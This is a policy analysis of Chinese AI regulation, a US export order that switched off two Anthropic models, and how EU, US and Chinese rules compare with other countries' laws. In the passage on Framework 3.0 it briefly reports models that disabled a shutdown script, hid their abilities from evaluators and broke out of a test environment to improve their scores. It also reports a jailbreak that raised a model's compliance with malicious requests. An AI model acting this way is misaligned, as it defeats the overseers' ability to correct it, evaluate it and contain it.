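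The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, with a declaration, to organise US partners around the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chip factories, data centres and models. The members want to invest together, protect sensitive technology and rely less on any country that could cut them off, mainly China. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign, and India joined during the New Delhi summit. The Netherlands, home of ASML, whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs, took part in the first meeting but did not sign at the time. The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 continued this approach.

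Like the summit declarations, the founding text creates no legal duty. But members have a more concrete reason to cooperate than allies had to follow the Bletchley Declaration, because the United States controls access to chips they want, and some members control materials or machines that American companies need.

The United States has kept its cooperation with China on AI limited. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. A week later, Trump told reporters that he had not wanted to do anything with China on AI, "because we're leading".

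## Chinese policy from the 2023 generative AI rules to 2026

China's first binding rules on AI took effect in March 2022, more than two years before the EU's AI Act entered into force. Its regulators have written separate rules for recommendation feeds, deepfakes, chatbots and AI companions, but the country still has no general AI law. The government also subsidises AI heavily and encourages developers to release their models for anyone to download. In July 2026 it founded an international AI organisation with 28 other countries.

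### A rule for each kind of product

Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes China's approach to AI regulation as "small-incision". The rules build on existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes most of them, often with several ministries.

| Date | Rule | Main requirement |
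|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Let users switch off personalised recommendations; no unfair price differences between customers |
| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis" (deepfakes and similar content) | Label misleading content; get consent before editing someone's face or voice |
| August 2023 | Interim measures for generative AI | Pass a security assessment before offering an influential service to the public |
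| September 2025 | Labelling of AI-generated content | Visible labels and hidden ones in the file |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Higher fines; general article on AI |
| April 2026 (issued) | Ethics review | Committee reviews research projects before they start |
| July 2026 | AI companions | Protection for minors and for users in crisis |

This method lets regulators act quickly when they see a problem, but it also spreads a company's duties across many texts, including some that are mainly about other subjects. For example, a draft law against cyberbullying published in July 2026 would require online services to monitor AI content, according to Conventus Law.

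The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They hold the provider responsible for what its service produces. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the political system, promotes terrorism or spreads obscenity. Providers must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and use lawfully obtained training data. If the service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the case.

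The CAC's stricter draft of April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, whereas the final text requires effective measures to improve accuracy. The final version also exempts research and any service that is not open to the public in mainland China. A bank can therefore use a model internally without filing it, and a developer can train and test a model of any size without being covered by the measures until it releases the model to the public there.

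### How a chatbot gets its filing number

A company must submit a filing for any public service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which covers practically any general chatbot. Such a chatbot cannot legally open to the public without one, although the filing is not officially a licence.

The company first assesses itself. A technical document of February 2024 from TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, gives exact numbers for this, and a national standard with much the same tests replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the company proceeds roughly as follows:

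1. It checks its training data. It may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. From the whole collection, staff read at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. It compiles at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The questions cover 31 risks, from subversion and separatism to discrimination, stolen trade secrets and breaches of privacy.
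3. It puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
4. It tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and at most 5% of a sample it should answer.

The last test stops a cautious developer from making its chatbot decline every question about politics, because the questions the chatbot has to answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes.

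The company then sends its results, keyword list and test questions to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials try the model themselves and pass the application to the national office, which decides. A company whose app only uses someone else's filed model follows a simpler process and registers with the local office.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and another 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Every app must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number. At the end of June the totals were 988 and 598, as Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports. Registrations grew by 60% in four months and filings by 26%, so the procedure has not stopped companies from releasing products. Its strictness is harder to judge because the CAC publishes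 only the successful filings.

### Labels, fines and AI companions

Since 1 September 2025, China has required companies whose services generate text, images, audio or video to add both a label that people can see or hear and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and mark the post as AI-generated if they find it. If they don't, they mark the post as possibly AI-generated when the user declares that AI made the content, and as suspected AI-generated when only their own detection software points to AI. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label, but they then become responsible for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

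The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical rules and risk monitoring, but gives developers no specific duties. The law's higher fines matter more to developers, since a company that fails to stop banned information from spreading can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) in the worst cases.

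The rules for AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to services that offer continuous emotional interaction. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, compares them with the draft of December 2025. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. The final text only requires the company to offer help and alert a guardian or emergency contact, which is much easier for a service with millions of users. But it is stricter on children. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and users under 14 need a parent's consent.

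These rules began as a warning in TC260's voluntary *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which listed emotional dependence on AI as a risk in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes the warning to public discussion in China of an American case involving the service Character.AI. The CAC had a draft rule three months later and a final rule four months after that.

The ethics measures of April 2026 apply earlier in a product's life. Companies, universities and research institutes must have a committee review AI projects before they start, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. An institution can pay a service centre to do the first review, but the same centre cannot also do the second. The measures' effect will depend on supporting standards that do not exist yet.

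### The general law that left the plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 plan left it out and mentioned only legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

The government has not explained the change. The most likely reason is that officials did not want to commit to fixed rules for a technology that was changing so quickly, while Chinese developers were catching up with American ones. Two articles in state media made that argument in April 2026, according to AI Safety in China. One said conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law, and both argued that such a law would be too rigid. The existing rules also made a general law less urgent, because the CAC could already keep a chatbot off the market.

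Legal scholars have kept writing drafts of an AI law anyway. The third group, at Nanjing University, proposed a 13-page "basic law", while the two earlier drafts were about 30 pages each. It would ban some uses of AI, such as manipulating minors and unlawful mass surveillance, and list high-risk ones, such as hiring and medicine, but leave the details to later regulations.

A general AI law has since returned to official plans. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), said China would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law. Wang also announced faster work on rules for data, computing power and particular uses, so the general law would probably supplement the targeted rules rather than replace them. The Caixin report gives no date for a draft.

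### Money for AI and the "AI Plus" plan

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan to put AI into science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The plan sets a target penetration rate for AI agents and smart devices of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It does not define how to measure that rate, and local officials who have to report progress may be tempted to count any product with a chatbot in it.

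The money comes from several levels of government. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $9 billion, started in 2025 and had invested in its first projects by October 2026, according to Caixin. The same month, state policy banks finished putting 800 billion yuan into projects focused on AI, the digital economy and other fields. Caixin's headline gives no separate amount for AI, so the 800 billion yuan total is a poor measure of what developers receive.

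Cities help companies pay for computing. In July 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of "computing vouchers", which cover part of a company's bill at a data centre. Some provinces with cheap power also cut electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips. The lower prices compensate companies because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work than the American chips that US export controls keep out.

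Companies cannot use vouchers to buy chips that are banned from sale. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, says the shortage of computing power is real but companies are adapting to it.

### Support for open-weight models

One way Chinese developers adapt to a shortage of chips is to publish a model's weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot do this with many of their models. Developers can then reach users abroad without running the model for them. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond DeepSeek* that wide adoption of these models may change which countries the rest of the world relies on for AI.

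The government likes open weights for similar reasons. They help build a market for Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards to poorer countries, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

In September 2026, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* acknowledged that users can remove the safeguards from an open model and that its developer cannot update every copy. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may respond with "tiered governance", presumably with tighter conditions for the most capable models. China also adopted new export controls on AI that autumn, but AI Safety in China concluded that they would not end the release of open weights.

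### What the safety rules are for

Critics often say that "safety" in Chinese AI policy mainly means control of what people can read, and the filing procedure supports this view. A company has to file because its service could influence opinion, however weak the model is, and the first group of risks it must test for is political. None of the 31 risks is about a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The same TC260 document tells providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it sets no tests for these.

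The draft ethics measures also combine the two aims. They require committees to confirm that a technology endangers neither human lives nor the social order led by the Communist Party, according to CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*.

Officials also learn little about misuse from content tests. In September 2025 the US institute CAISI reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI has a stated interest in promoting American AI, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

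Most evidence of serious work on frontier risks comes from non-binding documents. Framework 2.0 warned that extremists could obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI, and recommended keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that models acquire such knowledge in training.

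Framework 3.0, which TC260 drew up under the CAC's guidance, goes further. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last case closely resembles the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier. The framework also warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control. These passages go beyond what censoring chatbots requires. But the same text calls innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls among the safety risks, so it also serves economic and diplomatic aims.

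Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued in 2025 that the CAC was steering the industry through these annual frameworks instead of new binding rules. The companion rules have since shown that a framework can lead to binding rules within months. AI agents could be the next subject of such rules. In July 2026 TC260 published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, and a mandatory national standard is planned, according to MLex (2026). Another draft standard would sort AI applications into five security levels, each according to its most serious risk (China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*).

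China's counterpart to the British and American institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its creation as a pivotal moment for China's frontier AI policy. But the association is made up of existing research bodies and has no power to demand access to a company's model.

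Some companies have begun to take safety measures that the law does not require. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) praises Z.AI for releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages and for a "billion-dollar" bet on interpretability, research into how models work internally. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments but has not published the framework it promised there.

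Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot alone decided that this precaution was enough. It published the weights in November, so it can no longer withdraw them.

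The criticism describes China's binding rules fairly well, except that many of them also protect consumers, workers and children. It no longer reflects what Chinese regulators and researchers worry about. They study much the same frontier risks as their counterparts in London and Brussels, but no Chinese rule yet requires developers to show that a powerful model is safe in these respects before releasing it.

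### China's proposals to the rest of the world

China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations and has also made its own proposals. Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It calls for AI to stay under human control, for AI systems to be tested and classified by risk, and for developing countries to have a greater say, preferably through the United Nations. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and barriers that hold back other countries' AI, an obvious reference to American export controls.

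China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan. Its 13 points include shared computing infrastructure, open-source software, common standards, energy use and safety. On safety, it proposes risk assessments, sharing information on threats and joint emergency responses. Like the summit declarations, it is not binding and has no budget.

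On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026) reports that the number of founding members had risen to 38 by 9 November. China's legislature had ratified the agreement three days earlier, before any other country did, and the foreign ministry was still working to get the organisation running.

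UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence gave the new body some legitimacy, but WAICO could compete with the UN's own dialogue on AI. The founders named in these reports include neither the United States nor any EU country. WAICO is therefore poorly placed to agree limits on frontier models, since most of the leading developers are American.

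It could do more for access to AI. At the conference that followed the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries (Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026)). A thousand training places a year is few for more than a hundred countries, but governments can count them, unlike the voluntary platforms of the New Delhi Declaration. A country that trains its engineers on Chinese models may well keep using those models.

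## The three systems compared, and the laws of other countries

Suppose a company with €10 billion in annual turnover opens a new chatbot to the public in the EU, the United States and China in December 2026, and training the underlying model took more than 10^26 operations. Only China requires the company to complete an official filing first. But in June 2026 the US government caused Anthropic to switch off two frontier models worldwide, although it has no AI law for that purpose. Other countries have mostly chosen lighter rules than the AI Act, and several made their main decisions before the EU began to loosen its own rules.

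### One model under three sets of rules

The first five rows of this table cover law, and the last covers voluntary promises. The American column mainly follows California's SB 53 because no federal law sets such duties. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) includes the bill's official digest.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Notify the Commission, document the model, assess and reduce systemic risks (AI Act, Articles 52, 53 and 55) | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model (SB 53) | Pass a security assessment and complete the filing (Interim Measures, Article 17) |
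| Who tests | The developer; the AI Office may also do so (Articles 55 and 92) | The developer, under its own framework (SB 53) | The developer, then officials (Article 17 and the national standard) |
| Reports after an incident | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" (Article 55) | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (SB 53) | Illegal content (Article 14); major cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours (2025 reporting measures) |
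| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | $1 million per violation (SB 53) | 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million (Cybersecurity Law) |
| Power to stop the model | Restrict, withdraw or recall it (Article 93) | None in AI law; export controls, used once (Export Control Reform Act) | Withhold the filing or suspend the service (Articles 17 and 21) |
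| Voluntary promises | Outside evaluators; report cybersecurity breaches within five days (code of practice) | Government tests (June 2026 order); outside auditor (White House accord) | Precautions against frontier risks (Framework 3.0) |

The laws also cover different models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would trigger the EU's extra duties for systemic risk but fall below California's threshold. China's filing duty does not depend on computing power.

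California's report is the easiest of the three pre-release duties to meet. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it includes details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. Many developers already publish much of this in documents called model cards.

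California's law is clearer than the EU's, though, on models that a company has not released. Lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act applies before release. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. New York will require the same from January 2027. The Californian summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot check them.

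### How Washington switched off two models

Under Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its newest models. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

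David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help produce a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about. On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it relaxed the controls, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

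The order's legal basis was also disputed. Export law traditionally covers goods, software and technical information that reach foreigners, but Anthropic's customers used a model that stayed on the company's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the Commerce Department lacked this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Rozenshtein found the government's legal case plausible but the facts unclear. A company in Anthropic's position has good reason to comply before contesting an order, because deliberate violations of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison.

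On 26 June another developer said it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, describes the result as licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. That fairly describes the pressure on companies, which have seen what can happen to one that refuses. It describes the rules less accurately, because under a licensing system developers would know which models need approval and on what grounds the government can refuse it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covered.

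Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer might have to choose between the US government's wishes and a demand for access from the EU's AI Office.

The June order also affected customers outside the United States. European customers lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of a decision in Washington in which the EU had no part. The EU cannot do the same to American customers, because a recall under the AI Act applies only to the EU market.

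### Legal powers and actual practice

The company in the example could face a fine of €300 million in the EU, about 200 times the Chinese maximum. But the Commission has not fined any developer under the AI Act, and its record with the Digital Services Act suggests that a first fine could take years. Lawfare notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months of that law beginning to apply to large platforms in August 2023, but fined nobody in the first year. It issued its first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025. So four months without a fine under the AI Act is weak evidence that the Commission will not use its powers.

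The United States may be ahead of the EU in testing models in practice, although its law is weaker. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but there is no public record of it doing so. The American institute CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes these agreements as covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. American officials may therefore know more than their EU counterparts about a model when it is released. The EU's legal power is more useful when a company refuses to cooperate.

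China's filing system can keep a chatbot off the market, but its tests mainly cover content. A developer that only publishes a model's weights for download may not need to file.

Laws that are not about AI can also keep an AI product off the market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR against ChatGPT, which OpenAI then withdrew from Italy for about four weeks. Few companies face all three systems at once. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. In practice, most Western developers have to work out how to satisfy the EU, California and the White House at the same time.

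### Five countries that had to choose

Anu Bradford's term "Brussels effect" describes the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) explains two ways this can happen. A Guatemalan company that wants European customers has to follow the AI Act, which is the de facto effect. The company may then lobby its own government to impose the same rules on its local competitors, and if the government does so, that is the de jure effect.

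For the de jure effect, the best evidence comes from countries that were already writing AI laws when the EU changed course:

| Country | Result | Key date | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Comprehensive law, in force since January 2026 | Parliament passed it in December 2024 | 30 million won (about $20,400) |
| Japan | Law to promote AI | Parliament passed it in May 2025 | None |
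| Brazil | Bill based on levels of risk | Senate passed it in December 2024 | 50 million reais, in the bill |
| Canada | Lapsed bill | Parliament's session ended in January 2025 | C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, in the bill |
| United Kingdom | Postponed bill | Government promised it in July 2024 | No published bill |

**South Korea** came closest to the European model. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, ranks its AI Basic Act directly behind the EU's AI Act. The Korean law also has stricter duties for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending, labels for AI-generated content, and safety duties for the most advanced models. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, says it follows the example of the EU and Colorado. Both the Korean and EU laws use computing power to identify advanced models, although The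 Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* presents Korea's use of it as a key difference from the EU. The AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models.

The Korean penalties are far smaller. A company can be fined up to 30 million won for failing to appoint a representative in Korea or for refusing an inspection, according to Cooley (2026). That is less than many developers pay an engineer for two months. The government has also promised at least a year without fines or investigations, and Chambers and Partners expects it to make exceptions only in unusual cases. Ministry documents quoted by IAPP describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

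The ministry was already planning Korea's grace period in September 2025, two months before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, so the timing does not suggest that Korea copied the EU's delay. Korean officials could have followed the European debate about a pause, which had been public since July, but they also had their own reason for a grace period. The law was meant to build up the Korean AI industry as well as regulate it.

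There is little sign of American pressure on the Korean AI law itself. The two governments addressed online platforms and network fees in a joint statement of November 2025. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, written for American exporters, advises them to check compliance before launching a product. The summits probably had some influence on the law, since Korea opened its AI safety institute six months after hosting the Seoul summit, and the law gives such an institute a legal basis.

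**Japan** chose lighter regulation than the EU after a government expert group compared foreign approaches, including the AI Act, and recommended relying mainly on existing laws and voluntary guidance. The resulting law sets up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister. Under the law, the government can investigate when AI harms people's rights and advise the company responsible, but it cannot fine anyone. The cabinet sent the bill to parliament in February 2025, nine months before the omnibus proposal, so the EU's delay cannot explain Japan's choice. Internationally, Japan has mostly promoted the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code for AI developers that the G7 agreed in 2023 under Japan's presidency.

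**Brazil's** bill resembles the EU's law more clearly than any other country's except Korea's. It bans some uses, regulates high-risk ones more strictly and gives people rights when an AI system makes a decision about them. The lawyers who prepared the first draft for the Senate studied the EU's proposal along with other foreign laws. Senators softened the text before passing it, for example by removing social media recommendation systems from the high-risk list. The lower house then postponed its vote into 2026. In July 2025 the US government opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered digital trade and electronic payments. This could have made deputies more cautious, but the dispute centred on other subjects and there is no good evidence that it delayed the AI bill.

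**Canada** moved towards the EU's approach in late 2023, when the minister responsible proposed amendments to bring the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, then a bill, closer to the AI Act. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request during a leadership crisis unrelated to AI. The next government could have reintroduced it. But in June 2025, five months before the EU proposed its delay, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would stop concentrating so heavily on warnings and regulation. He pointed out that the United States and China had no wish to accept limits. His remark is the most direct evidence from the five countries that the great powers' position discouraged a law.

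**The United Kingdom** never planned to copy the AI Act. Its bill was to cover only the most powerful models and to make the voluntary testing agreements that grew out of the Bletchley summit legally binding. The summits therefore influenced Britain's plans more than those of the other four. According to press reports in February 2025, ministers postponed the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. They later wanted the bill to cover copyright too, which delayed it further. Britain now wants to secure an international agreement first, the proposed Manchester Compact.

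### What research says about the Brussels effect

*Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a comparison of AI rules in the EU, the US, Britain and China, reports researchers' view that the size of the EU market could make the AI Act a global standard in practice. It also raises doubts about enforcement, which would depend on many authorities.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) tests the idea by tracking changes in language model developers' privacy policies. The policies still use terms from the GDPR, even where the law does not require it, but the AI Act left only "faint traces". Only Mistral, a European company, referred to the Act explicitly, and it did so in a supplementary document. The study adopts another scholar's phrase, "Brussels Mirage", for this result. The study is good evidence of the GDPR's lasting influence but a rather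 weak test of the AI Act, whose duties mainly concern documentation, copyright and safety. A developer could follow all of them without changing its privacy policy. The Act's rules for general-purpose models had also applied for only a few months when the study came out.

*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) uses document analysis to examine the Act's reach in four African countries, including South Africa and Nigeria, and develops a readiness framework for organisations outside the EU. Document analysis can identify rules that a country shares with the EU, but it cannot easily establish whether officials copied them from the AI Act, took them from another country or arrived at them independently.

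*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects to treating compliance with EU rules as a sign that companies and governments accept European values, since they may only be managing risk. The Guatemala study adds that poorer countries may need large investments to comply with rules they had no part in writing. Both objections concern whether the Brussels effect is fair or legitimate, and both could be right even if the effect is strong.

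### Whether the EU's turn weakened it

The de facto effect has survived for frontier models, because the EU did not delay its rules for them and most leading American developers signed the code of practice. A developer has little reason to write a weaker safety framework for users outside Europe, since the risks come from the same model.

It is harder to say how much of this influence is European, because California also requires a safety framework, which Brookings says must be reviewed every year, and both laws build on what companies promised in Seoul. A common legal rule can also lower a company's own standard, as it did when Microsoft moved from reviews every six months to yearly ones.

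Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In September 2024 Meta released Llama models that could process images, but their licence excluded users based in the EU. If companies do this often, EU rules will change what Europeans can get without changing what is available in the rest of the world.

The delay clearly weakened the de facto effect for high-risk systems, at least for now. A hiring software company in Toronto or São Paulo that sells to European employers no longer has to meet the main requirements in 2026. Until it has to meet them, it has no compliance costs that it would want its local competitors to share, so it has no reason to start the lobbying that could lead to the de jure effect.

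Judging by the dates in the five countries, the EU's turn seems to have played a smaller role in the de jure effect. Japan chose a light law, Canada's bill failed and Brazil's senators softened theirs before the Commission proposed any change to the AI Act. Competition for investment and the attitude of the United States explain these outcomes better, and the EU faced the same pressures. Because of the turn, however, supporters of stricter laws can no longer cite a working European system for high-risk AI.

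South Korea may be able to enforce rules on AI in hiring and lending before the EU can. Its grace period could end as early as January 2027, more than ten months before the EU's rules apply. In that case, Brazilian deputies who want to know how such a law works in practice would have to study South Korea's.
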